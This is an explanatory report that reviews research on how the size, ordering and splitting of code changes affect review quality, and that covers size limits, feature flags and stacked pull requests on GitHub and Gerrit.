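### Useful comments at Microsoft

Czerwonka and colleagues reported that at Microsoft, the share of review comments that code authors considered useful fell as the number of changed files rose, but the decline became noticeable only at 20 files or more. This threshold is much more generous than a few hundred lines. It is hard to know how much weight to give it, because the paper, a short summary for a conference talk, gives neither the number of reviews nor the size of the decline.

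It does give figures for reviewers' familiarity with the code. When reviewers saw a part of the code base for the first time, change authors considered 33% of their comments useful. By the third review of the same code, this had doubled to 67%, and by the fourth it had reached the project's long-term average. A change that touches 20 files is likely to include code that its reviewer has never seen, so part of the apparent effect of size may come from unfamiliarity. If so, a team might gain more by choosing a reviewer who knows the code, or a different reviewer for each part, than by limiting the number of lines.

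The share of useful comments is not a detection rate either. A reviewer who writes one useful comment and misses nine bugs scores 100%. Still, authors who keep receiving useless comments may stop reading them closely, and that problem would not show up in a count of defects.

### Hurried reviews in Qt and Chrome

If long changes do harm because people rush through them, the parts of a program that received rushed reviews should have more bugs after release. An earlier study reported links of this kind in Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces. *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis with the original data and then applied it to six releases of Chrome. One of its measures was the number of rushed reviews, defined as those faster than 200 lines an hour.

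The repeat analysis did not consistently reproduce these links. In the original analysis of Qt 5.1, rushed reviews were among the strongest predictors of later defects, but in the repeat they had no significant effect. In Chrome, they were significant in three of six releases. Krutauz and colleagues then removed every measure of review from their models, leaving measures such as component size, earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on the component. For Qt 5.0, the share of variation that the model explained fell from 62% to 61%. For Chrome, it never fell by more than 2 percentage points.

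Krutauz and colleagues also used a Bayesian network, which models the relations among all the variables rather than treating one as the outcome. They found no direct link between review and later defects. Changes merged without discussion tended to affect files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. Someone who looked only at discussion and later defects would have blamed the missing discussion for an existing problem.

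This doesn't show that review is useless, because Chrome's developers have to review every change and the data contain no unreviewed code for comparison. Krutauz and colleagues also added up their measures by directory, which hides one dangerous 3,000-line change among hundreds of small ones. Like the flat revert rates at the company He and colleagues studied, the result is evidence against a large, obvious effect of thin review but can't rule out a less obvious one. It does make it hard to claim that reading more slowly than 200 lines an hour reliably prevents bugs.

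### An experiment with a known number of defects

Researchers can avoid all these difficulties by planting the defects themselves. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) gave 28 people a change with three deliberate defects and varied only how they presented it. The participants were 12 professional developers, six doctoral students and ten master's students. They reviewed code for JPacman, a small arcade game of about 3,000 lines that Delft University of Technology uses for teaching. They first had to add three features to the game to become familiar with its code.

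The change had about 100 lines in seven files and did two unrelated things. It gave one of the game's enemies a new way of choosing its moves, and it moved a method that all the enemies shared into their parent class. Half the participants received everything as one tangled change, while the rest received the new behaviour and the refactoring as two separate changes. Di Biase and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, after balancing them for experience and knowledge of the game. Everyone worked on GitHub at a time of their choosing, with their screen recorded.

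| | One tangled change | Two separate changes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |

Each group had 14 people looking for the same three defects, for a maximum of 42 detections per group. Reviewers of the tangled change made 48% of the possible detections and reviewers of the separated changes made 40%, so splitting the work did not help people find more defects. It also did not improve their understanding of the change's purpose, which di Biase and colleagues tested with a questionnaire. Participants did think the separated changes were better structured.

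The clearest difference was in false alarms, or reports of defects that don't exist. One person reviewing the tangled change complained that a loop never used its variable, although the variable controlled how many times the loop ran. Another said that only one class used a certain method, when its sibling classes used it too. Both could have avoided the mistake by looking further. In the recordings, people with separate changes seemed more often to open related files and follow chains of calls before commenting. This plausibly explains their greater accuracy, and the extra reading may also have taught them more about the program.

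Even this result is fragile, because six false alarms against one is a small difference in absolute terms. Di Biase and colleagues also tested several outcomes without adjusting for the chance that one would look significant by luck, arguing that such adjustments do more harm than good. With a standard correction for just the three kinds of comment in the table, the result for false alarms would no longer be significant.

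The finding that splitting a change did not help reviewers find more defects is also uncertain. Based on the published averages and spreads, splitting could plausibly lead the average reviewer to find anywhere from 0.8 fewer to 0.4 more defects, out of three. That rules out the large improvement some advocates of small changes might expect, at least for changes like this one, but a modest benefit is still possible. In an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues set out to replicate, students did better on review tasks when changes were separated, and took about the same time.

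The experiment is also one of the few checks on the 70 to 90% claim. The change was well under 200 lines, and the median participant read it at roughly 430 to 470 lines an hour, within Smart Bear's limits. Together, the two groups found 44% of the defects, so keeping the change short and reading it at the recommended speed fell far short of guaranteeing the claimed 70 to 90%. The participants were mostly new to the program and some were students, so a team that knows its own code might do much better.

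The experiment supports splitting unrelated work into separate changes, since this took reviewers no more time and may have made their comments more accurate. It provides much less evidence on whether to limit the number of lines, because both groups read the same 100 lines, too few to be tiring. Di Biase and colleagues acknowledge that the result might differ for larger or more complex changes, or for people who review many changes a day. They also had human-written code in mind, and a long change from an agent may have its mistakes in different places. To test the effect of size itself, researchers would have to plant the same defects in short and long changes and see whether reviewers still found them. Di Biase and colleagues cite one experiment, on working memory and the order of files, in which reviewers performed better on small changes.

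## Where does a reviewer's attention go in a long diff?

Reviewers look longest at the files that a review tool shows first, and comment on them most. GitHub and most other tools list changed files alphabetically, so how much scrutiny a file gets depends partly on its name.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss defects in long changes. Working memory, which holds information while a person is using it, has room for only a few items, so a reviewer may have forgotten the first file by the time they need to remember it. Attention may fade as the reviewer tires. Some defects can be seen only by considering two distant parts of a change together. Experiments have tested working memory fairly directly, but fatigue only in passing. The one experiment described below that moved related parts closer together was inconclusive.

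### Comments by file position

For *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub, of which 26,685 had at least one review comment from a person. In changes of two to ten files, files lower in the list tended to get fewer comments. The correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.20, or −0.15 when only the first version of each change was counted.

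Alphabetical order could produce this pattern even if reviewers paid equal attention throughout, because test files, for example, tend to come late in the alphabet and get fewer comments. Fregnan and colleagues therefore fitted a model that controlled for test files, lines added and deleted, and the number of people commenting. They still estimated that moving a file from the top of the list to the bottom lowers the odds that it gets any comment by up to 29%. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023), Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.12 in 9,475 code reviews from IntelliJ IDEA, a JetBrains programming tool.

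Reviewers are also less likely to comment on any given file when a change contains more files. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) estimates, from 330,343 changes of two or more files, that each additional file lowers the odds of a comment on a given file by 8.7%. At that rate, the odds are about four-fifths lower in a 20-file change than in a two-file change.

Rahman and colleagues also checked whether files lower in the list needed more bug fixes later. The share that did rose only from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in 30th. This small rise is hard to interpret because a file can be 30th only in a change with at least 30 files, so the comparison mixes position with size. The method also counts a bug fix against the earlier review whenever the next change to the file includes one, even if the fix concerns something else. By the same measure, ten-file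 changes had a rate of only 35%, while very small and very large changes were near 60%. Rahman and colleagues suggest that medium-sized changes give reviewers enough context without overloading them, but the measure is too crude to support a recommended size.

### The same defect in the first or last file

Fewer comments on later files don't prove that reviewers miss more there, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review five Java files with fewer than 300 lines in total. That size is within the usual recommended limit of 200 to 400 lines.

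Two of the files each contained a planted defect. In one, the documentation promised a 10% discount to members at levels 2 to 4, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. In the other, a missing `break` statement doubled the shipping cost to the UK. Each participant saw either the discount file first and the shipping file last, or the reverse, chosen at random.

| Defect | Found when first | Found when last | p-value |
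|---|---|---|---|
| Missing discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

Fregnan and colleagues report the discount result as 64% lower odds of detection. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures. When the file with the defect came first, 34 people found the defect and 22 missed it, compared with 18 and 32 when the file came later. The 64% fall in odds sounds larger than the 25-point drop in the share of people who found the defect. Rahman and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected, which confuses odds with probability and leaves out the defect for which position had no significant effect.

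Experienced programmers can recognise a missing `break` as a familiar pattern, but to find the discount error they have to compare the code with its documentation. Fregnan and colleagues think this may explain why position affected detection of only the discount error. That is plausible, but the effect of position may not differ between the two defects. From the published counts, putting the missing `break` first could have any effect from a 10-point disadvantage to a 28-point advantage.

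Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet 73% said the file's position had not affected whether they found the discount error. Reviewers who don't notice the effect are unlikely to correct for it. Since it appeared in such a short change, a limit of a few hundred lines won't remove it.

### Memory, fatigue and haste

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) reports the working memory experiment that di Biase and colleagues cite. Fifty people, nearly all professionals, reviewed three changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. In the first change, they saw 31 lines with three defects. They reviewed the other two in random order, one with 233 lines and ten defects, the other with 490 lines and nine defects. Forty-five participants also took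 a test in which they remembered letters while doing arithmetic.

Six of the defects were "delocalised", meaning that a reviewer had to combine information from several parts of the code to find them. In one, a call passed a column's old and new positions in the wrong order, which a reviewer could see only from the called method's definition. People with higher memory scores found more of these defects (a correlation of 0.24, p = 0.02), but not more of the others (−0.01). Some people with high scores still found few delocalised defects, so a good memory seems helpful but not sufficient.

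Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. Because some defects are harder to find than others, Baum and colleagues also compared detection rates for a single type, swapped arguments in a method call. Reviewers found the one in the small change 76% of the time and the two in the 490-line change between 32% and 40% of the time.

This comes close to testing the effect of size, which di Biase's experiment could not do, and the result strongly favours short changes. But everyone reviewed the small change first and read it far more slowly, at about 220 lines an hour compared with more than 1,200 for the longest, so the difference may come from haste as much as from size. If overloaded memory were the cause, the detection rate of people with low memory scores should have fallen more on the long changes, and there was no reliable sign that it did. The detection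 rate was 35% for both large changes, although one was twice as long as the other, but much of the longer one was code that had only moved.

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. Participants spent 30 minutes on their first large review and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on their second and found 3.0. However, they found slightly more per minute, and no fewer delocalised ones. They seem to have stopped sooner rather than become worse at reading. Neither the hours they had worked that day nor how tired they felt was clearly related to how many defects they found. Fagan's two-hour limit and Smart Bear's one-hour limit may still be sensible, but this experiment provides little support for either.

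### Putting related code together

Many reviewers already depart from alphabetical file order. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) examined 23,241 pull requests with at least two review comments and found that reviewers commented out of alphabetical order in 45% of them. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman and Codabux) surveyed 1,355 developers and found that only 10% thought alphabetical order was best, while 66% wanted tools to group files by dependency and let them customise the order.

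Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* (2017), asked what a better order would be. They interviewed 12 developers, surveyed 201 reviewers and analysed 292 reviews at one company, where the median review covered 11.5 files. They arrived at six principles:

1. Put related parts as close together as possible.
2. Give information before the reviewer needs it.
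3. If these two principles conflict, keep related parts together.
4. Treat closely related parts as a single block when arranging the rest.
5. If possible, show related parts on the screen at the same time.
6. Use an order that the reviewer can understand, and make the groups explicit.

Suppose the online shop starts giving refunds for items that never arrived. The change touches 12 files:

| | Alphabetical order | Grouped by purpose |
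|---|---|---|
| 1 | `bank/retry.py` | Calculate: `tests/test_voucher.py` |
| 2 | **`bank/transfer.py`** | Calculate: `orders/voucher.py` |
| 3 | `emails/refund.html` | Calculate: `tests/test_refund.py` |
| 4 | `emails/send.py` | Calculate: **`orders/refund.py`** |
| 5 | `ledger/export.py` | Pay: **`bank/transfer.py`** |
| 6 | `ledger/record.py` | Pay: `tests/test_transfer.py` |
| 7 | `orders/history.py` | Pay: `bank/retry.py` |
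| 8 | **`orders/refund.py`** | Record: `ledger/record.py` |
| 9 | `orders/voucher.py` | Record: `ledger/export.py` |
| 10 | `tests/test_refund.py` | Inform: `emails/send.py` |
| 11 | `tests/test_transfer.py` | Inform: `emails/refund.html` |
| 12 | `tests/test_voucher.py` | Inform: `orders/history.py` |

`orders/refund.py` calculates a refund of €12.50 and returns it in cents, as 1250. `bank/transfer.py` reads that number as euros and sends the customer €1,250. Each file looks correct alone and passes its own test. If the diff lists files alphabetically, the reviewer reads the transfer code first, then five other files before reaching the refund code that supplies the amount. Grouping the files by purpose puts the calculation immediately before the transfer, so the mismatch in units is easier to notice.

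But a list can put only a few related files next to each other. The email template also uses the refund amount, and the new order puts the template seven places from the calculation instead of five. If the template also prints 1250 as euros, that error is now harder to find.

### Tests of other orders

Baum and colleagues tested the ordering principles in the same experiment as working memory. Eighteen participants reviewed one large change in an order that followed the principles and another in an order that violated them, with each file kept whole. They found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Another 18 participants reviewed changes in which the order could also split up files. The good order had the higher median, but the bad one had a slightly higher average. Baum and colleagues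 had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but after dropouts they had 50, divided among three comparisons, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

Another approach is to start with the files most likely to contain problems. Bagirov and colleagues used the number of changed lines to predict which files those were, and checked whether sorting the largest changes first would have moved the files that attracted comments closer to the top. They scored each order by the position of the first such file, with 1 for first place, a half for second, a third for third and so on. Largest-first averaged 0.560 and alphabetical order 0.538. The gap was wider for Kotlin files, where largest-first averaged 0.538 and alphabetical order 0.448. The reviewers had seen the files alphabetically, which probably favoured that order. But a file with more changed lines gives reviewers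 more to comment on, and nobody reviewed code in the new order.

Reading tests first has better support. Bouraffa and colleagues describe an experiment with 93 developers in which those who started with the tests found the same share of defects in the production code as the others, and more in the tests. In their own data, 29% of out-of-order reviews of changes with both tests and production code had comments in a tests-first order, which suggests that some reviewers already do this. Of all out-of-order reviews, 21% followed a largest-first order, and 18% started with the files most similar to the change's description, as judged by a language model trained on code. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since there are only a few ways to order two or three files.

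### Automatic grouping and AI walkthroughs

Software can group some of the related edits in a change. Microsoft's ClusterChanges (2015) does this by tracing links in the code, such as those between a function's definition and its uses. Baum and colleagues report that ClusterChanges had positive results in a user study. *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* (Tao and Kim, 2015) presents another method, developed after an inspection of 453 open-source changes found that up to 29% mixed several tasks. Grouping edits in the display leaves the change itself whole, unlike stacking, which divides the work before review.

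Links in the code can connect a refund calculation to the function that pays the refund, but they may miss an email template that belongs to the same feature. Language-model review tools from 2025 and 2026 can also use the change's description. They group edits by purpose, explain each group and guide the reviewer from one to the next. This follows the advice to keep related parts together and make the groups explicit, but none of the experiments above tested such a walkthrough.

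The magazine Horizons reports a University of Zurich study in which checklists, a related form of guidance, made the search for defects more efficient. But a walkthrough tells reviewers what the code does as well as what to look for. If that explanation is wrong, they may read the code expecting it to be right. The notes that developers at Cisco wrote on their own changes raised the same concern. Reviewers may also benefit from looking through the whole change before following a guide. Di Biase and colleagues cite eye-tracking experiments in which people who spent longer on an initial scan of the code found defects faster.

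None of these studies varied both the presentation and the size of a change, so they don't show how much more code a person could review with a better display. Reordering files would probably redistribute attention more than increase it, because some file must still come last. Grouping related code has more potential, since it could save reviewers the work of finding it, but they would still need time to read it. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, review time predicted the number of defects found better than memory or experience did. Each extra 15 minutes was associated with finding about one more of the 22 defects.

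## How do organisations keep changes small?

Most organisations that want small changes ask for them in written guidelines and rely on reviewers to send large ones back. Some also use software that labels, warns about or blocks any change above a certain size.

### What Google and the Linux developers ask for

Google tells its programmers that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. In its book on software engineering, Google puts the limit for a small change at about 200 lines. None of these numbers is binding. Reviewers decide whether a change is too large and may reject it for that reason alone, although most will ask the author to split it into a series of smaller ones. Google advises authors to make changes smaller than they think necessary, because they have worked with the code from the start and the reviewer often has no context.

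The company SwitchDin has adapted Google's guide for its own programmers. Its version, *Small PRs*, lists two kinds of large change that are less of a problem. Deleting a whole file counts as about one line, and a change made by a refactoring tool that the team trusts completely can be larger, because the reviewer only has to confirm that the team wants it. Google expects authors to get their reviewers' consent before writing any other large change, and thinks they should almost never need to write one.

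Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, email each change to reviewers as a patch. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* asks for one logical change per patch and sets no limit on lines. A bug fix and a speed improvement to the same driver (the code that operates a piece of hardware) go in two patches, but a single edit repeated across many files goes in one. A whole new driver can also be one patch. *Posting patches*, in the same documentation, says that one line should be enough to describe each patch. The developers warn that if a patch fixes a critical security bug but also reformats the code around it, reviewers may well pass over it and lose the fix.

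The maintainers of the Linux kernel's networking code limit the number of patches to about 15 at a time. The kernel documentation's *Networking subsystem (netdev)* explains that reviewers put off a long series until they have a large block of time, but deal with a short one straight away. SwitchDin's guide similarly points out that it is easier for a reviewer to find five minutes on several occasions than half an hour once.

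The networking limit originally applied to each series, so an author with 40 patches could comply by sending three series at once. In January 2026, *docs: netdev: refine 15-patch limit* (Horman, 2026) proposed wording to rule this out. Horman wrote that the maintainers had always meant the limit to cover all the patches an author has waiting for review, with separate allowances of 15 for fixes and 15 for new features. An author could still get under the limit by putting more into each patch, but would then break the rule that each patch should make only one logical change.

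### Typical sizes before AI agents

People already wrote small changes before agents arrived. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 9 million changes that Google's programmers made between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change was about 24 lines, and about 35% of changes touched a single file. Sadowski and colleagues excluded unreviewed changes and tried to remove those made by automated processes, so the figures mostly describe people's own work. Medians were similarly small at Mozilla (34 lines in 2013) and at He and colleagues' company (35 lines in early 2025).

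*Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* (Rigby and Bird, 2013) compares code review at Android, Chrome, three Microsoft products and a project at the chip maker AMD. Despite very different cultures and deadlines, the projects had arrived at similar review practices, including keeping changes small.

A limit of 200 or 400 lines would therefore have affected only the largest changes.

### From custom to a blocked merge

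Custom is the weakest way to enforce a size limit, because it depends on reviewers being willing to send back a colleague's finished work. Google acknowledges that splitting a change after writing it can be a lot of work, and a reviewer who knows this may approve the large change anyway when a deadline is close.

Teams can also use software to discourage large changes, which avoids awkward conversations. In *Managing Large Pull Requests*, Silverstone describes tools from LinearB, which sells software for managing programming teams. The tools can label a change with its estimated review time, alert the author as soon as it exceeds the team's threshold, and assign an extra reviewer to a large change that will take a long time to read. Under the suggested thresholds, a change is small if it has fewer than 100 lines, and large if it has more than 400 lines or affects more than ten files. LinearB's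 AI reviewer never blocks a merge, so authors can ignore these measures.

A stronger option is to block oversized changes automatically. Google's review tool runs automated checks that can reject a change before it reaches a reviewer. Google describes these checks as a way to catch problems such as failing tests and bad formatting, and leaves size to the reviewer's judgement. A team can use the same mechanism to enforce a line limit, but it needs to allow exceptions for changes that can't be smaller. The team might require a second engineer to approve each exception and the author to write down the reason. If engineers approve exceptions every day, the limit is probably too low.

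The check also has to leave out lines that nobody needs to read. Suppose the online shop blocks changes of more than 400 lines, and a programmer adds a service that looks up customers' addresses:

| Part of the change | Changed lines | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file, in which a tool records the exact version of every library | 1,150 | No |
| Code that a tool generated from the service's definition | 420 | No |
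| Old address file, deleted whole | 260 | No |
| New product code | 190 | Yes |
| New tests | 140 | Yes |

The full count is 2,160 lines, but the reviewer needs to read only 330 of them closely. Without the exemptions, the check would block a reasonable change. LinearB likewise warns that removing large files can inflate its count of deleted lines.

Every exemption is also a way round the limit. A programmer could put handwritten code in the folder for generated files, where the check ignores it. The shop could prevent this by generating the files again and comparing them with the submitted ones. Lock files and deletions can be dangerous too, since a new library version may contain a security hole and a deleted file may have held the only check on a customer's age.

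Tests are harder to deal with. If they count towards the limit, an author who is 50 lines over can comply by leaving some out, but if they don't, an author can add hundreds of lines of tests that nobody reads. If a check subtracts removed lines from added ones, replacing 500 lines with 500 different ones counts as a change of size zero. LinearB tracks a cumulative count alongside its net figure, to capture the work done as well as the final state.

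The simplest way to get round a line limit is to split a large change at arbitrary points. Three pieces of 300 lines will all pass a limit of 400, even if none of them makes sense without the other two. A program that counts lines can't detect this, so someone still has to judge whether each piece makes sense by itself.

### Ways to split the work

One method is to refactor first and add the new behaviour in a later change. When Linux developers move code from one file to another, the patch that moves it must not edit it at all, so that reviewers can see any real edits separately.

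Another method is to split the work by layer, with one change for the database, one for the business rules and one for the web page. Programmers can first agree on how the layers will communicate and put in placeholders called stubs, so that they can work on all the layers at once. Each layer can go to a reviewer who specialises in it. But nobody can use the feature until the last layer is in place, and a mistake in the agreement between layers may go unnoticed until then.

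The alternative is a thin slice, which passes through every layer but does only one small thing. In Google's example, the programmers of a calculator app add multiplication as one slice and division as another. Each slice does something a user would recognise, so a reviewer can judge whether it works. But slices may overlap. Multiplication and division might both need the same new button style, and one slice has to include it.

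A feature flag lets programmers merge an unfinished feature without showing it to customers. It is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off:

```python
if flags.gift_cards and order.gift_card:
    return pay_with_gift_card(order)
return pay_with_bank_card(order)
```

While `flags.gift_cards` is off, every customer pays by bank card, even though the gift card code is already in the program.

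### Dividing a 900-line feature

Suppose the shop wants to accept gift cards and the whole feature comes to 900 changed lines. A programmer could combine these methods and send five changes:

| | Change | Lines | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move the payment code out of the checkout page into its own file | 180 | The shop works as before |
| 2 | Let staff issue a gift card and look up its balance | 230 | Staff can create cards |
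| 3 | Accept gift cards at the checkout, with the flag off | 310 | Customers see no difference, but tests can pay by gift card |
| 4 | Return refunds to the gift card, with the flag off | 188 | Customers see no difference, but tests can refund a gift card |
| 5 | Turn the flag on | 2 | Customers can pay by gift card |

The total is 910 lines because the flag adds ten. The first change only moves 90 lines, each of which counts twice. The second is a thin slice, with a database table, the functions that use it and a page for staff. The fifth is separate so that the shop can undo it quickly if something goes wrong. The later changes build on the earlier ones, so the programmer must either wait for each review or send the changes as a dependent chain.

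The third change, at 310 lines, is larger than Google's 200. She could split it into one change for cards that cover a whole order and another for cards that cover part of one. But a reviewer needs to see both rules together to be sure that the shop never charges a customer twice, so a single change may be better. Chromium advises authors to provide a design document for large pieces of work, so that the reviewer of each part can see how it fits into the whole.

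The program works after every merge. Linux developers similarly require the kernel to work after every patch in a series. One reason is that programmers use a Git command called bisect to find the change that introduced a bug. The programmer gives Git one version that worked and one that doesn't. Git picks a version halfway between them for her to test, rules out the half of the changes that can't have introduced the bug, and repeats. With 1,000 changes to search, this takes about ten tests. Git can pick a version from the middle of a series, so if that version is broken for another reason, it could lead the search to the wrong change.

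Flags cause a related problem. If the third change miscalculates the balance left on a card, customers won't notice until the fifth change turns the flag on. A search using the shop's normal settings would then identify the fifth change as the source of the error, although its two lines are correct. For this reason the Linux developers advise against adding code that stays unused until the last patch. LinearB and Google nevertheless recommend flags for features that would be unsafe half-finished. The difference is probably related to how they release software, since a website's owners can change a setting on their own servers, while the kernel runs on machines its developers don't control. The shop can reduce the problem by running its tests with the flag both on and off from the third change onwards.

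### When a small change is the wrong aim

Some edits are safe only if they are merged together. In the earlier refund example, `orders/refund.py` returned an amount in cents. If the shop decides to return euros instead, all code that uses the amount has to change in the same merge, or some customers will receive the wrong sum. Google gives a similar example in a handout from its testing blog, in which changing the type of value that a widely used function accepts may require edits to dozens of files. Such a change can still have a single purpose, even though it can't be small.

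A large change can often be split into small steps, though this takes longer. The programmer could add a second function that returns euros, switch the other code to it one file at a time, and then delete the old function. Each step is small and safe, but until the last one the shop's code has two nearly identical functions, and someone may call the wrong one. The extra work is probably worthwhile if the function is used in 200 places, but a waste of time if it is used in only four.

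Changes can also be too small to review properly. One developer sent the kernel's mailing list 500 separate patches for a single file, which made him unpopular. When a programmer adds a new function for others to call, SwitchDin's guide asks them to include an example of its use in the same change. Without an example, the reviewer can check that the function does what its author intended, but not whether anyone needs it in that form.

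Google admits that it can be harder to see how small changes fit into a larger scheme, and that some of its engineers dislike the preference for small changes. It calls small size an optimisation and advises other companies to allow an occasional large change.

### Does enforcement reduce defects?

The case for enforcing a limit rests mostly on reasoning and opinion. SwitchDin's guide argues that small changes are less likely to introduce bugs because people can think through their effects more easily. The networking maintainers report that short series get better review coverage, but neither source gives figures. Silverstone refers to studies in which the risk of a bug rises sharply beyond 400 to 800 lines, but doesn't name them.

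Newman and colleagues asked developers directly about blocking changes that were too large or complex. Of those who answered, 18% had used or seen such a block, and 11% put it among the two most helpful strategies they knew. About six in ten of the people with experience of a block therefore chose it. This was close to the two-thirds for the most popular strategy, expecting authors to review their own work first. Fewer than four in ten chose requiring a change to be ready before review, for example by passing its automated build. However, people could choose only from strategies they had encountered, so those who knew just one or two had little choice. The survey also measured developers' opinions of the block rather than its effect on defects.

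A company that tries to measure the effect could easily mislead itself, because any figure calculated per change, including the revert rate, can improve when authors split their work. Suppose reviewers miss five defects in the gift card feature. Sending the feature as five changes instead of one lowers the average from five missed defects per change to one, although customers meet the same bugs.

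A fairer test would count the defects in each finished feature, or per 1,000 lines of new code, and compare teams that introduced a blocking check at different times, as He and colleagues did with AI tools. It would also record reviewers' time, because a limit may work mainly by getting them to spend longer on the same code.

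## How do stacked changes work?

Stacked changes are small changes that build on one another and are open for review at the same time. They let an author start the next part of a feature before anyone has approved the previous part.

Without stacking, keeping changes small slows the author down. Suppose the programmer at the online shop has three changes to write, each depending on the one before. Each takes her a day to write and a colleague a day to review. If she waits for each approval before starting the next change, the work takes six days. If she stacks them, writing each change while her colleague reviews the previous one, it takes four. An agent might write each change in a few minutes, so almost all the time would be spent waiting for reviews. That would take three days if the reviews happen one after another, or one day if three colleagues review at once.

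### What each reviewer sees

Take three changes from the gift card feature and call them A, B and C. The programmer keeps each one on its own branch, which is a separate line of development in Git. A's branch starts from the main branch, which holds the shop's shared code. B's branch starts from A's, and C's from B's. As GitHub's *About stacked pull requests* explains, each pull request then shows only how it differs from the branch directly below it:

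| | What it does | Compared with | Lines the reviewer sees | Lines if compared with main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lets staff issue a gift card and look up its balance | Main branch | 230 | 230 |
| B | Accepts gift cards at the checkout | A | 310 | 540 |
| C | Returns refunds to the gift card | B | 188 | 728 |

The last column assumes that no line changes twice. B's reviewer reads 310 lines instead of 540, but those lines call `balance(card)`, a function that A adds, so he has to open A to see what it does. GitHub shows a map of the stack on each pull request to make this easier. GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* advises reviewers to read the stack from the top down to learn its purpose, then review it from the bottom up.

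### Revising A

Suppose A's reviewer asks for balances in cents instead of euros, to avoid rounding errors. The programmer corrects A, but B and C still build on the old version. She has to rebase them, which means that Git applies B's edits again on top of the new A, then C's edits on top of the new B:

```text
Before:            main ─ A  ─ B  ─ C
After rebasing:    main ─ A′ ─ B′ ─ C′
```

GitHub won't merge the whole stack until she has done this. According to GitHub's *Managing stacked pull requests*, she can press a button on the website or run a command on her computer. If A's correction and B's edits touch the same lines, the command stops and lists the conflicting files for her to fix. The same conflict can return at the next rebase, so *gh-stack*, GitHub's command-line tool for stacks, turns on a Git feature that saves her resolution for reuse.

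A rebase can also go wrong without a conflict. Suppose B contains this check:

```python
if balance(card) >= order.total():
    return pay_with_gift_card(order)
```

A €10 card now has a balance of 1000, while the total of a €50 order is still 50, so the shop accepts the card as full payment. Git reports no conflict because A and B edited different lines, and B's diff looks the same as when the reviewer approved it. A test could catch the error, but only if it calls A's real function instead of using a made-up balance.

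Some teams set GitHub to cancel approvals when the code changes. Since October 2026, approvals have survived a rebase that only brings in newer code from the main branch. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests generally available* (2026) describes this only for stacks that are otherwise unchanged, so revising A may still cancel the approvals for B and C. Having to approve them again is a nuisance if the revision only fixed a spelling mistake, but the switch to cents is a good reason to review B again.

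### Testing and merging the chain

According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, a change in the stack can merge only if it and every change below it have the reviews and passing tests that the main branch requires. B's branch includes A's code, so B's tests check the two together.

Changes merge from the bottom up. If the programmer merges C, GitHub merges A and B with it. If she merges only B, GitHub also merges A, leaves C open and rebases it onto the main branch. Many teams use a merge queue, which tests approved changes in order before merging them. If A fails there, the queue removes it along with B and C.

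The tests run separately for each change, and again after each rebase. If A needs four revisions and the programmer rebases B and C every time, the team runs its tests 15 times. A single large change with four revisions would need five runs. GitHub's *Optimizing CI for stacked pull requests* suggests running expensive tests only on the top change or on the lowest one that hasn't merged. Testing only the top is risky if the team then merges A without B, because A may depend on code that B adds. Testing the lowest is safer, but the team finds problems in C later. Trunk (2026), which sells a merge queue, avoids some repeated runs by testing a whole stack as one block.

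### A late objection to A

Suppose reviewers have approved A, B and C when the shop's finance manager reads A's description. He points out that the shop is allowed to sell gift cards of a fixed value but not to top them up. A therefore needs a rule that a card's balance can never rise. B only lowers balances, so it still works. C pays refunds by raising a card's balance, so the programmer has to discard it and write a version that issues a new card.

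She can remove C from the stack and merge the other two, but the 188 lines and the time a colleague spent reviewing them are lost. If she had waited for A's approval, and the finance manager had objected by then, she would never have written C. An author who stacks changes risks losing work if a lower change fails review, and the possible loss grows with the length of the stack. It makes sense to put the most doubtful decisions in A and show it early to anyone who might object.

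Something similar happens in real projects. In *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems*, Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) quote a reviewer who told an author that a change could not merge because its parent, the change below it, had been abandoned. They found that 33.5% of stacked changes moved to a different place in the code's history during review, not counting routine rebases. Most often, the author had detached the change from another that was still under review.

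### From emailed patches to GitHub

Linux developers have long emailed numbered series of patches, in which each patch applies on top of the one before. Gerrit, a review tool used by Android and Chromium, brought the same arrangement to the web. When a developer uploads a change that builds on one still under review, Gerrit links the two in a "relation chain". Phabricator, which began as an internal review tool at Facebook (now Meta), made "stacked diffs" a habit there.

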